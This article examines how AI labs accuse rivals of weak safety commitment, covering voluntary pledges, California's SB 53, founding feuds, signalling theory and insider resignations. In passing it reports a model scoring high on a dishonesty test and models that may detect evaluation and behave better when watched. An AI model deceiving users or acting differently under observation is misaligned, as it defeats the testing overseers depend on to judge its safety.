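# Accusations of weak safety commitment in the AI community and their use against rivals

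## The companies, their safety promises and the kinds of charge

Accusations of weak safety commitment are claims that a company building advanced artificial intelligence takes the dangers of its technology too lightly, or only pretends to take them seriously. They come from rival companies, former employees, outside researchers and governments. Many concern the companies' published promises about how they will test their systems and what they will do if a system proves dangerous.

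The companies are usually called labs, and they work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, makes Gemini. xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now owned by his rocket company SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok. Meta (the owner of Facebook), Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China are also labs.

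### What the labs have promised

Most of the promises are voluntary commitments, which are public safety pledges that no law enforces. The first large set dates from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced that seven companies had accepted eight commitments. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Jones Day, lists the companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not on the list because Musk had announced the company only nine days before.

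The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the promises. Among other things, the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means paying people to try to make a model do harm before its public release. They also agreed to guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could copy them. The sixth promise has mattered most to later accusers because it requires a written report for every significant new public release, covering the safety evaluations the company ran, the limits it found and the results of its adversarial testing.

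The scope clause limits the promises about particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Taken literally, this means a company need not report on a model that is only as good as its best rival's. The companies also kept the right to withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible, and they intended the promises to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

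A system card is the report a lab publishes with a new model, describing the model's safety tests and their results. xAI and Google call much the same thing a "model card."

A second set of promises followed at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, but not DeepSeek. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a lab's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework has to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable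 and explain how the company will keep its models below them. If the company cannot keep them below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", a pause commitment that is about as strong as a voluntary promise can be.

It is hard to hold companies to the Seoul text, even in argument. Each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories' approaches also "may evolve in the future", as long as they explain the change publicly, so one could argue that a company that weakened its framework and gave reasons has kept its word.

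OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google has a Frontier Safety Framework, and xAI has a Risk Management Framework. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed its earlier promise to pause.

California was the first American state to put some of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it, issue transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to the law firm Steptoe, violations might include failing to publish or update the framework, leaving out a required disclosure, or not filing an incident report. An analysis by the California Legislature shows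 that, before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements from the ban on misleading the public if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The nearest equivalent in Europe is the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, whose signatories accept similar obligations. New York has passed a law similar to California's. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under all of these, each company still writes the rules it must follow. She is an accuser as well as a source, since she writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to lab policies. By her account, Anthropic used a separate, much thinner document to comply with the California law, so the law doesn't cover the more detailed promises in its RSP.

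### Three labs that began as an accusation

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each came into being partly because their founders thought that somebody else could not be trusted with the technology.

The earliest trace of OpenAI is an email that Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied the same day that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that republishes such records.

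Altman did not say in that email what was wrong with Google. Musk gave a reason when he testified in April 2026. He said that in 2015 he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Musk's testimony, as reported by Reuters in *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, carried by Aaj News, Page answered that this would be fine so long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for his concern. Musk said that OpenAI exists because of that insult and that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit". The account relies on Musk's memory of a private conversation eleven years earlier, and he gave it in a case in which he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

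Altman gave the same court a different account. He testified that the founders feared artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that outdoes people at most things) might end up under the control of any one person, however good that person's intentions (Fortune, 2026). In Musk's account, Google was careless about human survival, whereas Altman's concern would apply even to a careful owner. Emails from the time, including some that Musk wrote, lend some support to Altman's version. In 2016, for example, Musk objected to DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", a complaint about power quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

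Within two years OpenAI's founders were making the same complaint about each other. In September 2017, during talks over a for-profit arm, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He reminded them that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, he wrote, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk himself could become the dictator. They also told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough.

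Musk left OpenAI in 2018. He said he wanted to focus on Tesla, and later said that OpenAI's drift towards profit had also bothered him, according to an AFP report in Space Daily. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury in 2026 that Musk had simply lost a power struggle and was motivated by "sour grapes".

A group of OpenAI employees broke away to found Anthropic in 2021. Murgia's Financial Times commentary, *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, gives the usual account, that they believed AI needed a more responsible steward than OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led the group and runs Anthropic, gave a slightly different account in a June 2026 television interview, Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman*. He said that there had been disagreements about safety, but that these alone would not have made him leave. He said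 he left because he could not trust the people in charge or believe that their values were what they claimed. Business Today (2026) also reported his remark from the interview, "Why argue with someone when you don't have the same vision".

Amodei, the person best placed to state the founding charge against OpenAI, made it about honesty first and safety practice second. He had said much the same before. In an earlier interview summarised by the news site The Decoder, he spoke of working for people whose motivations were "not sincere", and complained that the leadership kept decisions about governance, safety studies and releases to itself. Other accounts are less flattering to him or simply milder. In one reported history, also summarised by The Decoder, Amodei felt sidelined for years in fights over control of the language-model projects and over who got the credit, and safety was one issue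 among several. According to NDTV, he spoke only of a difference in vision and approach. These accounts can all be true, since people who distrust their boss tend to have more than one reason. None of the accounts comes from OpenAI's side.

xAI followed in 2023, and Musk aimed it at both of his predecessors. OpenAI was supposed to be "a counterweight to Google", he wrote that February in a post that The Blaze quoted, and had become a closed company chasing maximum profit under the effective control of Microsoft. In April he announced a "third option" on Fox News. His safety argument, as The Decoder (2023) reported it, was that an AI built to seek the truth about the universe would find humanity interesting and so would be unlikely to wipe it out, much as people do not set out to exterminate chimpanzees. Musk offered this as an analogy, and it is a thin one to found a safety plan on. He also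 complained that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, which has little to do with the danger of extinction.

When xAI launched in July 2023, Musk named Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, as its adviser (Science Times, 2023). He also told listeners that xAI deserved more trust than OpenAI or Google (gHacks, *Musk wants you to trust xAI more than OpenAI and Google*, 2023). Three years later he testified that the only way to keep AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it, then conceded that xAI is a for-profit company (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

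### Five kinds of charge

People who say that a lab "doesn't take safety seriously" may mean any of five things, and the evidence that would settle one is often irrelevant to another.

| Charge | What the accuser claims | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | The lab did something that its own published policy ruled out | The wording in force on the day, and a record of what the lab did |
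| Missing disclosure | The lab owed the public a report and did not publish it, or published it late | The duty to publish, and the date and contents of the report |
| Weak safeguards | The lab's protections would fail against a determined abuser, or against a model that misbehaves | Tests, preferably by outsiders with proper access |
| Poor safety culture | Inside the lab, people worried about risk lose to people who want to ship | Accounts from many insiders, internal messages, budgets |
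| Bad faith | The lab's leaders do not believe what they say about safety | Private words or costly decisions that contradict the public ones |

A broken promise is the easiest charge to check, because the accuser can compare two documents. Gallagher describes a clear case at xAI. In August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, xAI published a full framework in which it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher thinks that gets the risk backwards, since a coding model acts on its own more than a chatbot does. Readers can side with either, but they can check both figures themselves.

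In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. As Gallagher reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI conceded deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own over long stretches, an ability OpenAI says it has no robust way of measuring. Two outside readers, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear enough. The documents narrow this dispute to a sentence or two, which makes it more precise than most accusations, but nobody has the authority to settle what the wording means.

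The public record can show that a company did not publish a safety evaluation, but not whether it ran one. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance, but Google published no new report with this one. When the Midas Project asked for the evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones and was satisfied. A week later Google published a model card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Gallagher suspects had been running underneath Deep Think all along. Accusing a company of not running tests is a different charge from accusing it of not publishing them, and it needs more evidence.

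Documents alone can't show whether safeguards work. A system card records what a lab says it tried and what it says happened, but finding out whether a protection holds requires attacking it. Outsiders can do some of this testing, and Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have at times tested each other's models. Such tests can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that those testers did not get through. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that Anthropic told investors in September 2026 that its models may notice when they are being evaluated, and that this puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model behaves better when it is being watched, even a careful test can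 make it look safer than it is.

The main evidence about safety culture is what insiders say. Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, whose job was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he left in 2024, he wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a position to know, but he also went to work for Anthropic, a rival, and his account covers one company over one period from one person's viewpoint. Accounts from more insiders would help, especially from those who stayed or had nothing to gain. Numbers would help a little too. Anthropic has said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, but that figure is hard to judge without the same one from its rivals.

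Bad faith is the gravest of the five charges and the hardest to prove, yet chief executives seem to make it first. In a memo to staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging over a Pentagon contract "safety theater" and "mendacious". Altman had recently accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" over an advertising campaign. Neither man can directly know the other's motives. A private record that contradicts a company's public statements could count as proof, but such records mostly surface when a court orders their release, and even then they may not settle the question. Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 email is unusually good evidence of what they thought, because they wrote it with no public audience in mind, but it shows only that two close colleagues could not work out Altman's motives, not what those motives were.

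The trial also produced an example of the charge being made without checking. Savitt asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, and Musk said that the company could not be safe because it sought to make a profit. When Savitt asked about its "safety card", a loose name for a system card, Musk wondered why it would be a card. He based his conclusion about OpenAI's safeguards on its profit motive alone, and the same reasoning would also mean that xAI cannot be safe.

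In practice, people confuse the two ends of the table, usually by taking a broken promise as proof that the lab never meant it. The lab may well have broken the promise, but it could have made it sincerely and broken it because it was poorly drafted or because rivals did not follow suit. A cynical company can also keep every promise by making only easy ones.

### Worse than its rivals, or not safe enough

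Any of the five charges can also be relative (the lab does less than its competitors) or absolute (the lab does less than the danger calls for, whatever its competitors do).

The relative standard is easier to apply because it only requires comparing the labs with each other, and it is the one that customers and job-seekers can act on. But it doesn't show whether the best lab is good enough. Judging that requires a view of how large the danger is, and the parties disagree widely about this. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Wang and Soni. Anyone who shares that estimate will want precautions far beyond what any company now takes, while someone who thinks the figure is close to zero may find all of the labs overcautious.

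Anthropic does well by the relative standard and badly by the absolute one. Gallagher, who is critical of its recent decisions, calls it the company with the strongest safety reputation. Yet Anthropic says in its IPO prospectus that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity, that it cannot fully assess its models, and that new ones could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights this passage. Some of this is legal caution, since companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of. Still, if a lab must show that its models are safe enough for a danger of that size, Anthropic fails by its own description. Replying that OpenAI or xAI is worse would answer only the relative charge.

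The founders of all three breakaway labs argued that the technology was coming anyway and that it would be better in their hands than in someone else's. A former Anthropic researcher told Murgia that the companies are kept going by "fear that the next guy will do it even worse."

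## Why rivals accuse, and how much a listener should believe

People who have to choose between AI labs can rarely see how safe the labs are, so they rely on reputation. A bank that wants a model to answer customer complaints cannot watch Anthropic or OpenAI test one. A researcher with job offers from two labs has worked at neither, and a legislator mostly reads what the labs choose to publish.

Customers judge a lab's reputation against its competitors'. A bank that has decided to buy an AI system will buy from one of them, so a lab can gain as much when its competitor looks careless as when it looks careful itself. Accusing a competitor is also easier than doing real safety work, which takes staff, computing power and sometimes a delayed release, and which customers may never notice. An accusation takes one interview.

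The labs think that a reputation for safety attracts customers. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) relayed Dario Amodei's claim that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. If he is right, a competitor that loses its reputation for safety also loses sales. It may lose staff as well. Jan Leike, who complained about OpenAI's "shiny products," went to work for Anthropic.

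Accusing a rival is risky because the target may hit back and the audience may decide that no lab deserves trust. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a serious incident involving anyone's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A lab that persuades the public that its rival's models are dangerous may lead people to think its own are dangerous too.

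A lab's leaders may still sincerely believe that a rival is reckless, and that belief gives them another reason to race it. But a cynical lab would make the same accusation, so a listener cannot tell from the accusation alone whether it is sincere.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a general form of this problem. A sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk because sending it does not itself change either side's payoff and the receiver cannot check it. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone, the sender divides the range of possible truths into blocks and reveals only which block the truth falls in.

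Suppose a rival knows how careless a lab is on a scale from 0 to 100. If everyone expects the rival to exaggerate, it can't credibly report "63", because listeners would discount the number and the rival would inflate it to compensate. It might still convey that the lab is "fairly bad" rather than "fine".

How much a listener can learn from a speaker depends on how closely their interests align. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, cheap talk can reveal everything when the two have the same interests, but the listener learns nothing when one gains exactly what the other loses. Economists call the messages in that case babbling.

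A lab and its rival's customer share some interests but not all. Both would suffer if a model caused a disaster, but the lab also wants the sale, so it wants the customer to distrust the rival whether or not the rival deserves it. If the lab would make the same accusation either way, the customer learns nothing from it.

A listener has more reason to believe an accusation that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, situations in which people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they disclose. Accusations against labs fall all along this range. Amodei's word "mendacious" is close to cheap talk. The charge that xAI exceeded its own limit on dishonesty is close to the other end, since anyone can look up the limit and the score.

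A lab's silence can be informative when the claim at issue can be verified. If a lab could easily publish good test results and doesn't, a reader may reasonably guess that the results were poor. The guess is weaker if the lab has a decent reason to keep quiet. For example, in their White House promises, the companies reserved the right to withhold dangerous findings.

People can also make themselves believable by accepting a loss, or the risk of one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes credible signals as pledges whose makers will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if they back down. The signal works when the loss would be too great for someone who did not mean the pledge. Political scientists call the kind in which the loss comes later "tying hands". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this idea to how the United States could reassure its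 adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to trample them. It judges that public commitments help, especially from a government with a record of restraint, but that the loss of reputation from breaking them would probably not be enough by itself to make them credible.

A lab's pause commitment has the same weakness. It ties the lab's hands only as tightly as customers and staff are prepared to pull.

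Other signals cost money up front. CSET's work on AI and costly signals gave the example of Anthropic, which held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable one, giving up a head start it could never recover. This delay is better evidence of sincerity than a mission statement, though outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that it could have released the model sooner.

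Recruits who worry about AI want to hear that a lab would give up revenue for safety, but people about to buy its shares may not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale filing, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An accuser who compares what a lab tells the two groups has firmer evidence than one who guesses at its motives.

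### Rules that cost a rival more

Two well-known accounts of how firms use rules against each other came out of the US Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer-protection agency, in 1983. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, an agency working paper by Salop and Scheffman (1983), compares two ways of hurting a competitor. A firm can cut its prices until the competitor gives up, but this loses money now in the hope of profits later, and a large firm loses it faster than its small victim. Or it can raise the competitor's costs. This pays at once, even if the competitor survives, because a firm with higher costs sells less.

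Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that follow its price. At a price p, customers want D(p) units and the fringe supplies S(p, a), where a is how hard the dominant firm pushes its cost-raising strategy. The dominant firm sells the rest, x = D(p) − S(p, a), and earns px − C(x, a), where C is its total cost. Pushing harder reduces the fringe's supply but may also raise the dominant firm's own costs. The strategy is worth adopting if, at the old level of output, the price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost does.

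Suppose a new product standard adds $2 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $10 to its smaller rivals', and the market price rises by $5. The dominant firm makes $3 more on every unit, so it would lobby for the standard even though it raises its own costs. The gain is largest when customers can't easily do without the product.

Salop and Scheffman wrote about topics such as product standards, supply contracts and advertising races, but their logic applies fairly well to accusations about safety. The accused lab has to hire evaluators, answer lawyers and journalists, and perhaps pay more to attract researchers who would prefer a lab with a better reputation. If the accusation leads to a rule that every lab must publish long safety reports, a lab that already writes them spends little extra.

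But a rule that helps its sponsor can also be good. Salop and Scheffman consider conduct of this kind an antitrust problem when it is profitable for the dominant firm, injures competitors and leaves consumers worse off. A testing requirement that prevented real harm might meet the first two conditions but not the third.

The other account came from Bruce Yandle, then the agency's executive director. He had earlier reviewed proposed federal regulations and expected industry to welcome his attempts to get rid of expensive ones, but some company representatives were afraid that he would succeed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this by analogy with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. Regulators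 were content because the laws were easy to administer.

Sixteen years later, Yandle sharpened the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, arguing that a lasting social regulation needs both groups, one to supply the moral case and the other to supply the money. He added that bootleggers care about the details of a regulation. They would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it. His best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern states did too, because western coal had lost much of its advantage.

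People often misuse Yandle to dismiss a moral argument by pointing to who profits from it. A bootlegger's profit from a ban on alcohol is no evidence about whether alcohol ruins families. Yandle is more useful as a reason to read a rule's details. Signs of a bootlegger include lighter rules for existing firms than for newcomers and requirements to use one particular technology. By that standard California's SB 53 looks fairly innocent, since its main duties don't apply to small developers. Among large developers, however, it is least burdensome for those that already had a safety framework. The same lab can easily be both Baptist and bootlegger. Critics who think the profit motive has taken over speak of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them.

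### What accusers gain, and what hypocrites lose

An accusation also improves the accuser's image. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed that listeners take moral condemnation as a sign that the speaker behaves morally, and that they hate hypocrites because the sign is false. The paper tested this in five studies.

The first study had 619 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Each read four stories, in which a member of a track team took performance-enhancing drugs, a student cheated on a take-home chemistry exam, an employee missed a team deadline and a hiking-club member had an affair. The researchers varied who condemned the behaviour and whether readers learned how the character they would rate had behaved. Condemning the behaviour made the character seem more trustworthy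 and likeable, but only when readers had no information about the character's own conduct, and most people who judge a lab have no such information about the lab.

In the second study, a character earned more credit by condemning an act than by saying outright that he did not do it. In the third, participants thought worse of someone who downloaded music illegally after condemning the practice than of someone who downloaded it and denied doing so. In the fourth, participants rated "honest hypocrites", who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it, no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. The fifth study tested whether any confession would help. Participants did not forgive hypocrites who admitted to a different, equally serious fault, so confession seems to help only when it corrects the false impression.

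These stories were about invented individuals, and people may judge companies differently. The explanation is also disputed. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported on experiments by O'Connor and colleagues about a man who felt guilty for selling harmful opioids and gave money to the arts. Participants found him more hypocritical when the gift fully relieved his guilt than when it didn't relieve it at all. The researchers concluded that people object to someone gaining unearned moral benefits, even if he has sent nobody a false signal. Under both theories, people would resent a lab that benefits from a safety reputation it does not deserve.

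If the results do carry over, a lab that advertises its safety will gain more by condemning a careless rival than by praising its own precautions. That should make listeners wary, because an eager accuser may have something to hide. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan cite research arguing that people who enforce a norm are more likely to have broken it in private, yet audiences see them as more sincere in following it.

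A lab that publicly advocates safety should also face more criticism when it falls short. Anthropic would attract more anger than xAI for the same lapse, since xAI has claimed less, so the amount of outrage is a poor guide to the danger. Candour should reduce the criticism if it addresses the same issue. Anthropic's admission that it cannot fully assess its models should weaken a charge that it oversold its testing, but would not help it answer a charge that it broke a promise about something else.

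Admitting in advance that a principle has exceptions is riskier. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog, Landy and Levine, 2023) reported six studies with 3,545 participants. Speakers who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, fared worse than hypocrites who took an absolute line against it. Unlike the honest hypocrite of the earlier study, who upholds the rule but admits breaking it, these speakers loosened the rule itself. A lab that says "we will pause only if our competitors do" may likewise lose more goodwill than one that promises unconditionally to pause and later breaks the promise. If so, labs have a reason to overpromise, and accusers will continue to have broken promises to cite.

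### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the source of an accusation matters. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 30% of labs fall below some safety standard. A rival accuses a lab with probability 0.8 if the lab is below the standard and 0.6 if it is not, because the accusation is useful to the rival either way. An insider who would have to give up shares or a career to speak accuses the lab with probability 0.30 if it is below the standard and 0.03 if it is not.

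Now imagine 1,000 labs. Of the 300 bad ones, rivals accuse 240. Of the 700 good ones, they accuse 420. So 240 of the 660 accused labs are below the standard, or about 36%. Insiders speak out at 90 of the bad labs and 21 of the good ones, which makes 90 out of 111, or about 81%. As formulas:

- after a rival's charge: (0.8 × 0.30) ÷ (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.70) ≈ 0.36
- after an insider's charge: (0.30 × 0.30) ÷ (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.70) ≈ 0.81

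| What the listener observes | Probability if the lab is below standard | Probability if it is not | Belief that it is below standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.30 |
| A rival accuses | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| The rival stays silent | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| An insider speaks | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| The insider stays silent | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

How far an accusation should move a listener depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. The insider is ten times as likely to accuse a bad lab as a good one, while for the rival the ratio is only 4 to 3. It takes eight rivals, each with separate evidence, to move a listener as far as one insider. Eight rivals repeating the same leaked memo count as one. The rival's silence is more informative than its accusation, because a silent rival has passed up a chance to attack, which it rarely does.

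The insider's 0.03 is somewhat suspect now that labs are big. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 in September 2026. If each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of denouncing a sound lab and a 1 in 1,000 chance of denouncing a bad one, a sound lab of that size has about a 41% chance of producing at least one accuser, and one accusation raises the listener's belief only to about 0.51. Whether one person or several have spoken therefore matters a good deal at a large lab.

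A rival's motive to accuse affects only one number in this calculation, the 0.6. It makes a charge against a good lab more likely, which weakens the charge as testimony, but it doesn't change what a published document contains. Suppose a listener checks the record, and the check finds a fault 95% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there is not. If it finds one, the listener's belief rises from 0.36 to about 0.92. If no rival had said anything, the same result would have raised it from 0.30 to about 0.89. Once the check has found a fault, it hardly matters who made the charge, and the accuser's motive is no longer a good reason to dismiss it. Rivals can even be useful here, since they employ people who can understand a technical safety report and have a strong incentive to read it closely.

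### Four checks

A listener can turn all this into four questions to ask of any accusation.

Others can more easily check a charge that specifies an act, a date and the promise it broke. When Musk criticized OpenAI's safety in court, he gave none of these. A vague charge may still be true, especially when a confidentiality agreement keeps the speaker from giving details, but a listener can do little with it until someone supplies them.

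A claim is also more credible when people with opposed interests agree on it. If two rivals of OpenAI both call it reckless, the second adds little to the first because they share a motive. An admission by the accused is much stronger evidence. For example, OpenAI's own concession about GPT-5.3-Codex carries more weight than any competitor's complaint about the model could. A rival that defends a lab deserves similar attention if it would profit from that lab's failure.

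Listeners should also consider whether the accuser meets the same standard, but with care. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people tend to call someone a hypocrite when they want to reject the message. If xAI breaks its own framework, any flaws in OpenAI's remain. Still, the double standard suggests that the accuser may not believe in the rule it is citing, or that the rule is harder to meet than the accuser implies. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* treats objections to hypocrisy as a way for a society to keep its moral signals reliable. If labs could condemn each other at no risk to themselves, listeners would soon have no reason to believe them.

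Finally, a listener can check whether the charge was later confirmed. Court records, incident reports and late disclosures sometimes settle the matter. They also give each accuser a track record, which helps in judging the next charge as long as someone counts the charges that failed as well as those that held up. The evidence also has to support the specific accusation. Google's late model card lent some support to the suspicion about which model was running Deep Think, but none to a charge of skipped tests. Some charges can't be confirmed in time to be useful. If a critic says that a lab's carelessness will end in catastrophe, only the catastrophe could prove it conclusively, and people have to decide how seriously to take the warning before then.

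## Charges from employees who leave

Employees know things about a lab that a rival, a journalist or a customer has to guess. They work with unreleased models, and they may know which tests the company skipped, how much computing power a safety team received and which objections managers overruled. But a large lab divides up its work, so someone who trains models may know little about security, and a safety researcher may never hear why the leadership approved a release.

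Speaking out can put an employee's money and career at risk. Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest (become the employee's property) over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares, and shares in a private company are hard to sell without its cooperation. A critic may also need a reference from the managers he criticises. If he has signed a confidentiality agreement, the company can sue him for giving details. Because of these risks, an insider's charge carried much more weight than a rival's in the worked example above.

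Published resignations are a skewed sample. People who leave a lab happily, or for more money, rarely write essays about it, and reporters have little reason to call them. Some critics also gain from leaving, through public attention or a job with a competitor. But legal agreements and rising share prices keep some unhappy people quiet. Nobody knows how large either distortion is, so the number of angry essays is a poor measure of how many employees agree with them.

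### Leike and the missing computing power

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint on the day he made it. He also said his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so this part of his complaint was about a broken promise as well as a poor culture.

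Altman replied on X that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He did not say whether the team had received the 20% of computing power it was promised. In an article on the later resignation of Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, the Obsolete Newsletter cited an earlier report that the promised computing power never came, which, if true, means Leike understated the problem.

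OpenAI then broke up Leike's team and merged its members into other groups, according to *Openness on OpenAI* by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who belonged to the team while on leave from his university. Aaronson called Leike's exit a shock. A company can reorganise safety work without doing less of it, and OpenAI made roughly that argument in 2025 about its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as the team's head to become an intern on a healthcare project. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and a single committee oversaw it, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. But Candela was the second head of Preparedness to leave the post in less than a year, and OpenAI had announced neither change.

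Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI a month before Leike, told Fortune (2024) that the company had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described them as people "individually giving up". These figures come from a critic, and would be more informative if compared with turnover on OpenAI's other teams. But they include people who left quietly, so they are less skewed than a collection of resignation letters.

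### Agreements not to criticise

Some of those people may have had a reason to say nothing. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company. The company tied these agreements to vested equity, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, so people who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing pay they had already earned.

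Altman replied that month that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. His reply confirmed that the clause existed, leaving only his knowledge of it in dispute. The independent writer Gwern, a harsh critic of OpenAI, maintained that as of July 2025 the company could still forbid former staff to sell their vested shares. Such a ban may frighten someone whose wealth is mostly in those shares nearly as much as confiscation would.

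Critics made a similar allegation against Anthropic, saying that its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses and a ban on revealing them, and that it backed off only after OpenAI was criticized. An Anthropic co-founder said publicly that the agreements had been ambiguous. Former employees disputed this, saying that the ban was explicit and that Anthropic had rejected at least one attempt to change the terms.

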